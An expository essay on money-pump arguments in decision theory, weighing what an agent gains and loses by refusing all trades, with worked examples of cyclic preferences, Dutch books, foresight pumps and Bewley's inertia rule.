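# Refusing All Trades: What It Costs an Agent to Be Unexploitable

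## Money pumps and the option of refusing to trade

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent when offered, that leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Decision theorists use the idea to argue about which patterns of preference are rational. The usual example is an agent with cyclic preferences, which prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, so it would always rather have something other than what it holds. An exploiter can trade such an agent from A to B to C and back to A, charging a fee for each trade.

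An agent, whether a person, a firm or a piece of software, can avoid money pumps by refusing to trade. Blanket refusal is the policy of declining every exchange offer, and a refuser is an agent that follows it. A refuser always ends with its status quo, the things it holds if it makes no trade, so no exploiter can take its money by offering exchanges. But a refuser also can't take a job, buy a house or go into business with anyone.

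A preference here ranks one item against another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so an agent can prefer B to A while thinking poorly of both. For preferences to form a cycle, all three must hold over the same period. Someone who swaps vanilla for strawberry on Monday and swaps back on Thursday may have changed her mind, which would not make her preferences cyclic.

### One round of the pump

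Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), illustrates the money pump with ice cream. Jones prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She starts with a pint of vanilla, and a seller, Mr Whippee, announces that he will offer her the three swaps in that order. Dougherty lets Jones name her own price, but suppose instead that Mr Whippee charges one dollar per swap and that Jones would pay up to $1.50 for each.

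| Swap | Jones now holds | Paid so far | Value to her of this swap alone | Her position compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla for strawberry | Strawberry | $1 | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Strawberry for chocolate | Chocolate | $2 | +$0.50 | −$3.50 |
| Chocolate for vanilla | Vanilla | $3 | +$0.50 | −$3.00 |

Every swap looks to Jones like a gain of fifty cents. At the end of the round she has the vanilla she began with and three dollars less, and Mr Whippee can start again. (The −$3.50 in the middle row is the two dollars she has paid by then plus the $1.50 by which she prefers vanilla to chocolate.)

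A lower fee slows the pump but doesn't stop it. If the exploiter charges any amount f below the smallest premium Jones would pay for a swap, n rounds cost her 3 × n × f. At a dollar per swap, 300 dollars last Jones a hundred rounds, on the substantive assumption that growing poorer doesn't make her less keen on ice cream. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds the assumption that whoever strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so will give up at least a little of something to get it. Without this assumption, an agent could avoid the pump by never caring enough to pay. The exploiter can charge anything the agent would rather keep, not only money.

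Jones loses her money to the pump even if the trader means well. Dougherty remarks that Mr Whippee might be a kindly old man who wants everyone to have the flavour they like and charges a token fee.

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) gives a money pump example in which a Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the ranks are adjacent, because the prestige outweighs the $500 difference in salary. But he prefers being an assistant professor to being a full professor, because the $1,000 difference outweighs the prestige. The head of department charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate, then another $25 to move from associate to full. As Mr. S. turns to leave, the head recalls that he would rather be an assistant professor, and offers to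 arrange that too. The paper credits Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring the example. Gustafsson traces the term "money pump" to a later text by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips (1965).

For Davidson and colleagues, a rational choice picks an option to which the chooser prefers no other. Mr. S. cannot make such a choice, because whichever job he takes, he prefers another. This problem is slightly different from losing money, and Gustafsson doubts that they meant the $25 payments to show more than the lack of a rational choice. The problem will come up again, because it is also hard to say what the best trading policy would be for an agent with no best option.

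Mr. S. has a sensible reason for each of his three preferences, and the cycle appears only when they are considered together. A group can also have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose a third of a committee ranks the options C, B, A from best to worst, another third ranks them B, A, C, and the rest rank them A, C, B. Two thirds then prefer B to A, two thirds prefer C to B, and two thirds prefer A to C. An official who always follows the majority will therefore have cyclic preferences.

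### Why the argument matters

The money pump carries a good deal of weight in decision theory because of what it is supposed to establish. The orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty, which Steele and Stefánsson, in *Decision Theory*, summarise as the advice to prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability, gives every outcome o a number u(o), its utility. If an option X leads to each outcome o with probability p(o), its expected utility is

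EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o),

the probability-weighted average of those numbers. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent whose choices one can describe as picking the highest such average on a fixed scale. It need not do any sums. The description only has to fit.

No such description fits Jones. It would need u(strawberry) to exceed u(vanilla), u(chocolate) to exceed u(strawberry), and u(vanilla) to exceed u(chocolate), which makes u(vanilla) greater than itself. So an agent that wants to avoid cycles has a reason to move towards the theory, though acyclic preferences alone are not enough to satisfy it. The full theory follows from four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Independence requires the order of two options to stay the same when each is mixed with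 the same third option at the same odds. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no odds could offset them. Gustafsson defends each axiom with a separate money pump, but concedes that the one for continuity is only almost a money pump.

Together, these arguments seem to leave an agent with two options, which are to become an expected-utility maximiser or to be open to a series of trades that drains its money. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro built on this idea when he argued that advanced AI systems will turn themselves into rational economic agents.

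Gustafsson holds that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep for free, and that preferences which force an agent to do so in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation. His argument does not depend on how often agents meet exploiters, and he says he is not trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful. A separate, practical claim is that agents with cyclic preferences will in fact lose their money. Whether they will depends on who is making offers and whether the agent has to accept them.

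### Schick's reply

In his 1986 article "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps", the philosopher Frederic Schick challenged the inference that an agent with cyclic preferences will suffer losses. *Dutch bookies* refers to the betting version of the argument, in which someone with inconsistent odds accepts bets that together guarantee a loss. Henry Kyburg had already raised the objection in 1978, according to *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, but Schick's article made it well known.

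He challenges an assumption about how the values of trades add up. The pump works only if Jones values each swap as if she had made no others, so that three swaps worth fifty cents each are together worth $1.50 to her. But the three swaps together return her to vanilla and cost her three dollars, so if she values the package by what it delivers, it is worth minus three dollars. The $4.50 difference is the sum of the three premiums she was willing to pay. Her preferences between flavours do not require her to value a swap the same way regardless of the swaps before it.

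Now suppose Jones keeps a record of her swaps. She notices that they are leading her back to where she started, and she places no value on further ones. In Schick's words, which Dougherty quotes, she can see that she is being pumped and "refuse to pay for any further deals". She keeps most of her money, and her preferences are still cyclic, because she gives the same three answers as before when asked about any two flavours on their own.

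Schick's agent can also look ahead. Mr Whippee has announced his offers, so Jones can work out what she would do at each one, as Gustafsson (2024) explains in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*. If she held the chocolate, she would pay to get vanilla back. Swapping strawberry for chocolate would therefore leave her with vanilla and three dollars poorer, and she would rather keep the strawberry. Knowing that she will decline the second swap, she makes the first. She ends with strawberry, having paid one dollar, and by her own valuation she is fifty cents better off than when she began. Gustafsson accepts that this defeats the old pump, but he presents a redesigned one that exploits agents who reason this way.

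The backward-looking version faces a different objection. Suppose Jones sees the pattern just after she has bought the chocolate. She has spent two dollars that she can't get back. She can keep the chocolate or pay one more dollar for a pint of vanilla, which she values at $1.50 more than the chocolate. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson says that declining at this point gives weight to a sunk cost: the chance of having vanilla for free has passed, and it is irrational to mind being pumped for its own sake. The table supports the narrower point that Jones does worse by declining. Stopping with the chocolate leaves her $3.50 worse off than at the start, while buying the vanilla and then stopping would leave her only $3 worse off.

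That argument is about where in the round to stop. It does little to restore the practical threat, since an agent that quits at the wrong moment loses $3.50 once, while one that never quits loses everything. Schick's reply doesn't answer the complaint that something is wrong with Jones's preferences to begin with. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, describes the long-standing objections as ways to avoid exploitation without resolving the irrationality behind it. This limitation is serious for someone who wants a theory of rational preference, but acceptable to someone who has to decide whether an agent's money is safe.

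### Refusing from the start

Schick's agent and the refuser both turn down Mr Whippee, but Schick's agent does so only once it has recognised a pattern. It needs a memory of its past trades and some skill at telling a circle from a run of ordinary purchases, and it may pay for a round or two before it stops. It still trades with everybody else. The refuser needs neither memory nor judgement, because it declines every offer for the same reason. It never pays Mr Whippee anything, but even here it misses a gain, since the Jones who looked ahead made fifty cents from the same series of offers.

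Such a rule also makes an agent miss possible sure gains, as the betting version of the argument shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* entry notes that an agent with inconsistent odds can always prevent a sure loss by refusing to bet, but that the same odds also make a sure gain possible, since a bookmaker who took the other side of the bets would be handing the agent money. Similarly, suppose a careless trader sends Jones round the ice cream circle backwards and pays her two dollars each time to take the flavour she likes less. She accepts each swap, because two dollars more than makes up for the $1.50, and she finishes with her vanilla and six dollars that she would have missed by refusing to trade.

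The natural measure of what it gives up is the opportunity cost of refusal: the value of the best trading policy open to the agent minus the value of making no trade. In symbols,

opportunity cost = V(best policy) − V(no trade).

Refusing every trade is one of the policies open to the agent, so its cost relative to the best policy is never below zero. It is zero only when nothing on offer would have helped. Suppose Jones, besides meeting Mr Whippee, has a bicycle worth $25 to her and a neighbour who will pay $40 for it. Ignoring the fifty cents she could make by careful timing, her best policy is to sell the bicycle and decline the ice cream trades, which makes her $15 better off. Refusing all trades therefore costs her $15. The three dollars a round that refusal saves her from losing to Mr Whippee don't reduce this cost, because it is measured against the best policy, which also saves them,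 rather than against accepting every trade.

The definition has the same problem that Davidson and colleagues found in the case of Mr. S. No option within a cycle is best, so there may be no "best trading policy". This is a small problem for Jones, because her cycle covers only three flavours of ice cream and she can rank bicycles and cash as well as anyone. If an agent's cycles run through everything it cares about, the subtraction makes sense only with some outside measure of value, such as money.

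How much an agent loses by refusing all trades depends on who is offering them. It gives up very little if it is surrounded by exploiters, but most of what trade could have brought it if it is surrounded by employers, suppliers and honest neighbours. Judging a refusal rule therefore requires estimating how much value the agent would forgo in the conditions it will actually face. Competition might also remove agents that refuse. If agents that trade grow richer, get copied more often or take over the places of those that do not, a refuser might keep every cent it started with and still disappear.

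## Stating the refusal rule and checking which losses it prevents

Someone who answers the money pump by saying "I would just refuse" could mean several things. The philosopher David Lewis, in a passage that Levy quotes, remarked that sneaky bookmakers are rare and that "if ever you see one coming, you can refuse to do business with him". An agent can follow this advice only if it can recognise an exploiter. It could instead follow a rule that needs less judgement, such as declining every exchange, declining only exchanges that somebody else proposes, or declining any exchange it has already made once. Declining every exchange is the only one of these rules that prevents all money pumps, and an agent that declines only the exchanges others propose can still lose everything it has.

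### Declining every exchange

Let h₀ be what the agent holds at the start and hₜ what it holds after the t-th offer. Each offer proposes that the agent give up something it holds and receive something else. If the agent declines, its holdings stay the same, so hₜ = hₜ₋₁. A refuser declines every offer, so hₜ = h₀ for every t. Paying a fee would change the agent's holdings, so a refuser never pays one.

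This argument holds whatever the agent prefers, however many traders it meets, and whatever those traders know. Money-pump arguments usually assume that the exploiter knows no more than the agent, because losing to a better-informed trader need not be a sign of irrationality. For example, a dealer who knows that a car's engine is about to fail can cheat a buyer whose preferences are consistent. A refuser is safe from better-informed traders too, because it never trades.

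The argument does rely on two assumptions. The agent's holdings change only when it accepts an offer, and it is always free to decline.

### Declining unsolicited offers

Now suppose that Jones, whose preferences between ice creams are still cyclic, turns away every trader who approaches her but still goes shopping. A sign at an ice cream parlour says customers can exchange vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla, at one dollar per swap. Each swap is worth $1.50 to her, as before, so if she judges them one at a time, she makes all three. She goes home with the vanilla she brought and three dollars less, and she can lose another three dollars the same way tomorrow.

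The parlour owner may know nothing about Jones's preferences and may have set the dollar charge to cover the cost of handling the tubs. Steve Omohundro's definition of exploitation, in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), still covers this case, because it requires only that a system lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values, whether or not anyone is trying to take them.

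Declining unsolicited offers does help when some step of the cycle is available only if someone offers it. Universities don't post prices for moving between academic ranks, so the professor Mr. S. would have been safe from his head of department if he had ignored every proposal and made none himself. But an exploiter who learns of the rule can advertise the trades publicly instead of proposing them to the agent.

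### Declining repeats

A different rule lets the agent make each exchange it likes, but only once. This puts a ceiling on its losses. Among n goods there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The agent can't prefer each member of a pair to the other, so it will pay to swap in one direction at most. If it makes each of these swaps no more than once, then

number of fees paid ≤ n(n − 1)/2.

That comes to 3 fees for three goods, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. At a dollar per swap, Jones can lose at most three dollars in fees. She may still feel worse off than that if the seller leaves while she is holding chocolate, since she prefers vanilla.

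With ten goods, an exploiter can't reach the ceiling of 45 fees. Each good belongs to nine pairs, and passing through a good uses two of them, one on the way in and one on the way out. Because nine is odd, at least one pair goes unused at each of the eight or more goods where the series neither starts nor ends. Each unused pair involves only two goods, so at least four pairs go unused and the exploiter collects at most 41 fees.

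The ceiling holds only if the agent defines an exchange by the goods that change hands. If vanilla for strawberry at $1.00 and vanilla for strawberry at $0.99 count as different exchanges, the seller can change the price by a cent and offer the trade again. He can also invent new goods, such as strawberry in a blue tub. Gustafsson faces a similar problem in describing outcomes, and proposes treating two outcomes as the same if it would be irrational to care about the difference. On that principle, the blue tub probably doesn't count as a new good, but a new flavour does, and the ceiling rises roughly with the square of the number of goods.

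A weaker version of the rule declines a repeat only if it comes from the same trader. Several exploiters can then each collect a fee for the same trade. With k traders, the maximum number of fees is k × n(n − 1)/2, so a hundred sellers, or one seller using a hundred names, can collect 300 one-dollar fees from Jones.

A rule against repeating trades also requires a reliable memory, which blanket refusal does not. Taken literally, the rule would let an agent buy bread only once, so anyone who adopts it has to decide which goods it covers. Reserve margins and trading budgets avoid that difficulty and limit losses without a record of past swaps.

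### Why judging each offer separately is weaker

An agent could also try to judge each offer as it comes, without a rule, by considering what is likely to follow. Jones made fifty cents this way when Mr Whippee's offers ended with her first refusal. Dougherty points out that such foresight protects Jones only if declining the first trade secures the status quo.

Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes an exploiter who repeats any offer the agent declines. Suppose Mr Whippee announces that he will make exactly three offers, each for the next flavour in the cycle after whatever Jones is holding at the time. What she ends up with then depends only on how many offers she accepts.

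| Offers accepted | Jones ends with | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | Vanilla | $0 |
| One | Strawberry | $1 |
| Two | Chocolate | $2 |
| Three | Vanilla | $3 |

Jones prefers each row to the one above it by fifty cents, but she prefers the top row to the bottom one by three dollars. She decides by backward induction, predicting her last choice first and then reasoning back to the present. At the third offer she will accept whatever she is holding, since the next flavour is worth $1.50 more to her and costs a dollar. She knows this at the second offer, so she is choosing between one more swap and two, and she prefers two. At the first offer, she therefore expects to accept the other two. If she declines now, she will finish with chocolate and have paid two dollars. If she accepts, she will finish with vanilla and have paid three, which she prefers. She therefore accepts all three offers,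 even though she knew from the start how the series would end.

Jones can get the top row only by declining three times, and she predicts that she won't. Rabinowicz proves that the same thing happens with any number of goods and rounds, provided that the fees never grow large enough to reverse the agent's preference for the next swap. An agent that expects to accept all m offers after the current one can only choose between m and m + 1 more swaps, and the extra swap always moves it one step further along its cycle.

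The sign in the parlour window is similar, because it stays up after Jones walks past. If there is time for three swaps before closing, looking ahead doesn't protect her either. She would do better to make every refusal final. Declining the first offer would then leave her with vanilla for good, and declining the second would leave her with strawberry. Reasoning backwards under this rule, she buys the strawberry and stops, just as she did when Mr Whippee gave up after one refusal.

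Dougherty's own pump doesn't require Jones to predict her later choices. She starts with a pint of each flavour, and Mr Whippee offers the three swaps one after another. Each swap replaces one pint with a pint she likes better, so at a dollar each she gains fifty cents by accepting it, whatever she does about the other two. If she accepts all three, she ends up with one pint of each flavour again and has paid three dollars. Dougherty acknowledges that this works only if Jones's preference between two flavours doesn't depend on how many pints she has.

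It also works only if her choices are causally independent. Dougherty considers a case in which declining the first swap would cause Jones to decline the rest, and accepting it would cause her to accept the rest. She should then compare refusing all three swaps with accepting all three, and she should decline. A standing policy connects her choices in the same way. If Jones follows one, she has already decided how to respond to every offer, so she doesn't decide separately whether to swap this pint of vanilla.

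### Paying at the first offer

Critics of backward induction object that it relies too heavily on an agent's future rationality. To predict what she will do after declining Mr Whippee's first offer, Jones has to assume that she would choose rationally from then on, even though declining would itself have been irrational. The critics see no reason for someone who has just made a mistake to be so sure that she won't make another. Rabinowicz thought that a short series of trades avoided this problem. Dougherty found an error in his defence, since Jones can face the second offer after she has already chosen wrongly.

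Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, get round the difficulty with what they call the Upfront Money Pump. Mr Whippee again makes up to three offers, but this time he leaves as soon as Jones accepts one. Translated into her flavours, the offers are:

1. Pay one dollar and keep your vanilla.
2. Swap your vanilla for chocolate, free of charge.
3. Swap your vanilla for strawberry, free of charge.

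Jones accepts the first offer, though it looks absurd. If she reached the third offer, she would take the strawberry, which she prefers to vanilla. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between chocolate now and strawberry later, and she prefers chocolate. So at the first offer she is choosing between vanilla for a dollar and free chocolate. Vanilla is worth $1.50 more to her than chocolate, so she pays the dollar.

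Jones doesn't need to assume that she would act rationally after a mistake. Suppose declining the first offer were rational. She would then still be rational at the second offer, where she would take the chocolate. But she prefers vanilla minus a dollar to chocolate, so declining the first offer would not have been rational.

The payment can be very large. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the series to about a hundred million offers, in which the last costs one cent and each earlier offer costs one cent more than the next. If no one-cent difference changes the agent's preferences, it accepts the first offer, pays $1,000,000.02 to keep what it already had, and receives no further offers.

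If Jones has decided to refuse every trade, she turns down all three of Mr Whippee's offers and keeps her vanilla without paying anything. The policy isn't ideal even here, because the third offer was a free pint of something she likes better. But it protects her from a money pump that careful reasoning doesn't prevent.

Looking ahead can also lead an agent to decline too much. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes a problem in which the trader takes the agent backwards through its preference cycle and pays it at the end. Mr Whippee might offer Jones chocolate for her vanilla, then strawberry for the chocolate, then vanilla plus one dollar for the strawberry, and leave if she declines any of them. At the last swap she would keep the strawberry, because she prefers it to vanilla by $1.50 and he is offering only a dollar. Knowing this, she would keep the chocolate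 at the second swap, and so she keeps the vanilla at the first. Accepting all three swaps would have left her with vanilla and an extra dollar, which she misses just as an agent that refuses all trades would.

### Gustafsson's objection

Gustafsson treats the plan of declining everything as a case of resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even where one would have chosen differently without it. In *Money-Pump Arguments* he considers what such an agent prefers when it declines. At the third offer of the Upfront Money Pump, Jones can have strawberry for free. If she still prefers it to vanilla, all things considered, then declining goes against her own preference, which Gustafsson thinks is irrational. The dollar that the plan saves her doesn't justify declining, because it was at stake at the first offer, and the third is only a choice between two pints of ice cream.

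Perhaps adopting the plan changed what Jones wants, so that she now prefers vanilla to everything Mr Whippee can offer. Then she is no longer acting against her preferences, but her preferences are no longer cyclic. In Gustafsson's words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments", since having to change one's preferences to escape the pump seems to confirm that something was wrong with them.

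Jones might instead have made herself unable to accept. Gustafsson finds this implausible as an account of planning, because people can break their plans. He adds that an agent that can bind itself has an extra option, which the description of the problem should include, and that an exploiter could make that option too costly to be worth taking. But the exploiter can do this only if the agent is still deciding on its policy when the exploiter arrives. The exploiter can't do this to a firm whose charter has barred it from trading for the past ten years, because that firm has already paid whatever the rule cost to adopt.

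These objections are about whether the refuser is rational. They don't show that such an agent can't exist or that it would lose money. If Jones leaves the strawberry on the counter, she may be irrational, but she still has her vanilla and her dollar. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) give a more general reason to separate irrationality from exploitability. They show that behaviour can satisfy none of the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps.

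Rabinowicz is less severe than Gustafsson about resolute agents. He regards resoluteness as a form of self-control, which varies between people and tends to weaken over longer periods. He thinks it is good to have, but that rationality doesn't require it. He also notices a problem that resolute agents face and refusers don't. A resolute agent surveys all the outcomes it could reach, picks one worth choosing, and follows the plan that leads there. If its preferences run in a cycle and it has no way to choose from the whole set, it has no plan to follow. A refuser keeps the status quo without having to judge it the best outcome.

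Gustafsson's objection does leave a practical worry. An agent has to follow a refusal rule exactly when she would rather break it, so the rule protects her only as well as her self-control does. In a group, the rule has to bind everyone who can spend the group's money. Rabinowicz gives the example of a married couple with common assets. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. Neither has cyclic preferences, but a trader can sell the wife y for x, sell the husband z for y, and then sell the wife x for z, collecting a fee each time. If only the husband refuses to trade, this pump stops at the second step, after the wife has paid once.

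### Losses that refusal does not prevent

A refuser is safe only while it can decline and keep what it has, and sometimes it must choose something. Levy discusses a version of the money-pump argument, published by Gustafsson in 2013, in which Mr. S. has no post and must make a single choice among all three academic posts. Nobody is offering him a trade, so he has nothing to refuse, and whichever post he takes, he prefers another. Levy replies that Mr. S. could still choose sensibly, for instance by picking at random or by considering the three posts together instead of in pairs. A policy of refusing trades doesn't provide any such method. It also doesn't help a tenant whose lease has ended and who must pay one landlord or another.

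In other cases somebody else decides what happens when the agent does nothing. Many subscriptions renew unless the customer cancels. Under a similar contract, Mr Whippee could move Jones to the next flavour every Monday and charge her a dollar unless she objects by Sunday. If she signed it before she became a refuser, and she refuses by ignoring his letters, he can pump her for a dollar a week indefinitely. She can protect herself by objecting every week, but then she has to read every letter, and each missed week costs her a dollar.

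Holdings can also lose value while the agent keeps them. Jones's vanilla melts if her freezer breaks down, and she can't buy a new one. Money loses value more slowly, but at 3 per cent inflation, $100 kept in a drawer for ten years will buy only what $74 buys today. A refuser that owns a machine can repair it only with parts it already has.

A threat has the form of an offer, but declining it does not guarantee that things stay as they are. If a man threatens to smash Jones's freezer unless she pays him twenty dollars, she can refuse and lose a freezer worth much more. A reputation for never paying may help her, since a man who knows he will get nothing has less reason to threaten her. It won't help if he hasn't heard of her policy, or if he would enjoy smashing the freezer anyway.

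Refusing all trades does not prevent theft, because a thief doesn't offer a trade. A refuser may be more exposed to theft than other people, since most of what people do about it involves buying something, such as a lock, an insurance policy or a guard's services.

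## Finding the sure gains that a refusing agent passes up

Some of what a refusing agent gives up is easy to measure because it doesn't depend on probabilities. A sure gain is a set of trades that together leave the agent better off whatever happens. Jones's neighbour is offering one when she says she will pay $40 for a bicycle that is worth $25 to Jones. Other sure gains appear only when an agent considers several trades together, since each trade may look like a gamble on its own.

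### Two bets that together pay five dollars

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes two bets on a proposition H. Let H be that it will rain tomorrow. Under Bet A, the agent loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it stays dry. Under Bet B, she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. She knows from the start that she will be offered Bet A and then, immediately afterwards, Bet B, and that her opinion about the weather won't change in between. She cares only about money, and an extra dollar is worth the same to her however many she has.

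| Bets accepted | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |
| A only | −$10 | +$15 |
| B only | +$15 | −$10 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

Whatever the weather, an agent that accepts both bets wins one, loses the other and finishes five dollars ahead, while an agent that refuses both gains nothing.

Accepting both bets isn't always best. Someone who is 90 per cent confident of rain would do better to accept only Bet B, which has an expected value of 0.9 × $15 − 0.1 × $10 = $12.50. Her opportunity cost of refusing both bets is therefore $12.50. The opportunity cost is at least $5 whatever an agent thinks about the weather.

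One person who offered both bets would be certain to lose five dollars, but the bets could come from two people who disagree about the chance of rain. Suppose a pessimist thinks that rain is 65 per cent likely and an optimist thinks that it is 35 per cent likely. The pessimist offers Bet A, which brings him $10 if it rains and costs him $15 if it doesn't, so he expects to make 0.65 × $10 − 0.35 × $15 = $1.25. The optimist offers Bet B and also expects to make $1.25. An agent who accepts both bets gains five dollars whether or not it rains.

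An expected-utility maximiser never turns down both bets. If p is the probability it gives to rain, then

expected value of Bet A = 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p,

expected value of Bet B = 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10.

Bet A is worth accepting on its own if p is below 60 per cent, and Bet B if p is above 40 per cent. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions.

It matters that the agent hears about both bets in advance. If she declines Bet A without knowing that Bet B is coming, and then declines Bet B, she has turned down two separate gambles and was never offered a sure five dollars. Her refusals may therefore be sensible, even though she misses out on the same five dollars as she would have if she had known.

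### Books that guarantee a gain

The philosopher Alan Hájek built a parallel argument on the fact that inconsistent odds can bring a sure gain as well as a sure loss. Suppose Jones thinks that 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against her by selling her both tickets for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she is sure to lose 20 cents. If she instead sells both tickets to a customer at the same prices, she is sure to gain 20 cents.

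The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the parallel argument the "Czech Book Argument". If the possibility of a sure loss showed that people should have consistent odds, the possibility of a sure gain would seem to show that they should not, so the two arguments appear to cancel out.

Hájek restores the difference by assuming that an agent accepts bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones. Suppose someone with consistent odds values each ticket at 50 cents. If a seller offers her both tickets at 40 cents each, she buys them and gains 20 cents whatever the weather. An agent with consistent odds can therefore collect sure gains, but only inconsistent odds can expose it to a sure loss, at least from a finite set of bets that it considers fair or better. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the underlying theorem in 1955: if an agent's odds obey the laws of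 probability, no set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss.

An agent with consistent odds therefore gets the refuser's protection against Dutch books without giving up any gains. It can still lose individual bets, and consistency is hard to achieve because the laws of probability require certainty about every logical truth, including ones too complicated for anyone to have checked. An agent that doubts its own consistency has some reason to be careful about betting on difficult theorems, but that doubt doesn't justify refusing to trade the bicycle.

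### Safety without giving up gains

Suppose an agent has ten mushrooms and ten peppers and would always like more of either. One trader offers it a pepper for a mushroom. Another offers it two mushrooms for a pepper. If it accepts both offers, it ends with eleven mushrooms and ten peppers, one mushroom more than if it declines both.

Nobody can money-pump an agent that declines these trades, but its choice doesn't fit any utility scale on which more mushrooms are better. It could have had eleven mushrooms and ten peppers, which would score higher than what it kept. An argument from money pumps to a utility function therefore needs two separate conditions, that the agent is safe from money pumps and that it doesn't pass up sure gains. These conditions are easy to confuse because an expected-utility maximiser satisfies both.

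Cubitt and Sugden also formulated a requirement they call maximal opportunism. They found that behaviour can satisfy it and be invulnerable to money pumps without meeting any of the standard consistency assumptions. To derive a single ranking of the options, they had to add two further conditions. The ranking then also obeys the sure-thing principle, which means that if two options give the same result in some event, that result doesn't affect which one the agent prefers.

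An agent can avoid exploitation without giving up all its gains. Jones can do this by accepting a swap only if she prefers the result both to what she holds now and to what she held at the start, counting everything she has paid. She buys strawberry from Mr Whippee, which puts her fifty cents ahead, then declines the chocolate, which would put her $3.50 behind. In the Upfront Money Pump, she declines to pay a dollar for her own vanilla, declines the free chocolate and accepts the free strawberry, which an agent that refuses all trades would miss.

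Jones's preferences between flavours still form a cycle, but she never finishes below her status quo by her own valuation. She can still lose her gains. If Mr Whippee meets her just after she has sold the bicycle, he can pump her until most of the $15 profit has gone. But an agent who refuses every trade stays at the status quo, so at worst Jones ends up no better off than if she had refused them all.

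### Gains that a group turns down

Groups can pass up sure gains even when each member behaves sensibly. Suppose Alice and Bob accept outside trades only if neither objects. One trader proposes to take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and Alice objects. Another trader proposes to give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob, and Bob objects. If they had accepted both trades, Bob would have had what he started with, and Alice would have had two more peppers. She could have given him one, leaving each a pepper better off.

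An outsider can't money-pump Alice and Bob, because if a trade would leave either of them worse off, one of them will object. Perhaps many real systems are like this. A firm or an animal that lets others drain its valuable resources will lose them to competitors, so there is strong pressure to prevent such losses. There may be no comparable pressure to collect every gain that several parties could share. If so, we shouldn't expect a market to behave like a single agent with a utility function, even if every trader in it has one.

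The reply is that Alice and Bob have missed an arrangement they had good reason to look for. If they both want peppers and can talk to each other, they would arrange for Alice to compensate Bob. Even if the rules forbade compensation, they might still find a way to gain. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two trades an outsider offers them. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1. In the other, their positions are reversed. If they waited for the toss, whoever stood to lose the dollar would object. But if they agree beforehand to accept either trade, each has an expected gain of $499,999.50.

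Whether a group passes up shared gains depends a good deal on how easily its members can make and keep agreements. Two neighbours can agree about the peppers in a minute, but thousands of strangers in a market can't, and the organs of a body can't make contracts at all. A refuser makes agreement impossible even between two neighbours. If Bob refuses every trade, the second trader can't get his two mushrooms, and Alice misses out on her extra peppers. She would gladly pay Bob to change his mind, but he would refuse that trade too.

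### Bewley's inertia rule

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule similar to Alice and Bob's for a single agent that isn't sure what probabilities to use. Elga illustrates this uncertainty with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be more toothpaste seems arbitrary. Some philosophers and economists think a reasonable person could give a range instead, such as 10 to 80 per cent.

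Under Bewley's inertia rule, an agent leaves its status quo only for something that is better under every probability it considers admissible, so it refuses any trade that looks good under some of these probabilities and bad under others. Suppose its admissible probabilities of rain range from 10 to 80 per cent. The expected gain from each trade below is linear in this probability, so checking the two ends of the range is enough.

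| Offer | Expected gain at 10% | Expected gain at 80% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A alone | +$12.50 | −$5.00 | Decline |
| Bet B alone | −$7.50 | +$10.00 | Decline |
| Both bets as one package | +$5.00 | +$5.00 | Accept |
| Win $15 if it rains, lose $1 if not | +$0.60 | +$11.80 | Accept |
| Sell the bicycle for $40 | +$15.00 | +$15.00 | Accept |

An agent following Bewley's rule refuses some trades, and it refuses more as its range of probabilities widens. If the range shrinks to a single number, the agent accepts any trade with a positive expected gain. If the range stretches from 0 to 100 per cent, the agent accepts a bet on rain only if it would gain whether or not it rains. Even then, it would sell the bicycle and take the package of two bets, both of which an agent that refuses all trades would turn down.

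The rule also protects the agent from money pumps, provided that its range and its tastes stay the same and it compares what it would hold after each trade with what it holds now. Each trade the agent accepts raises the expected value of its holdings on every probability in the range, so a series of accepted trades does too. The agent therefore can't return to its original holdings with less money, because that would lower the expected value.

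*Money-Pump Arguments* nevertheless defends the completeness axiom, which this agent violates because it doesn't rank Bet A above a dollar, below it, or equal to it. An agent that swaps freely between things it can't rank could lose money. It might exchange a dollar for Bet A, because it doesn't prefer the dollar, and then give up Bet A for nothing, because it doesn't prefer Bet A to having nothing. It would then be a dollar poorer. An agent that follows the inertia rule would refuse the first trade and keep the dollar.

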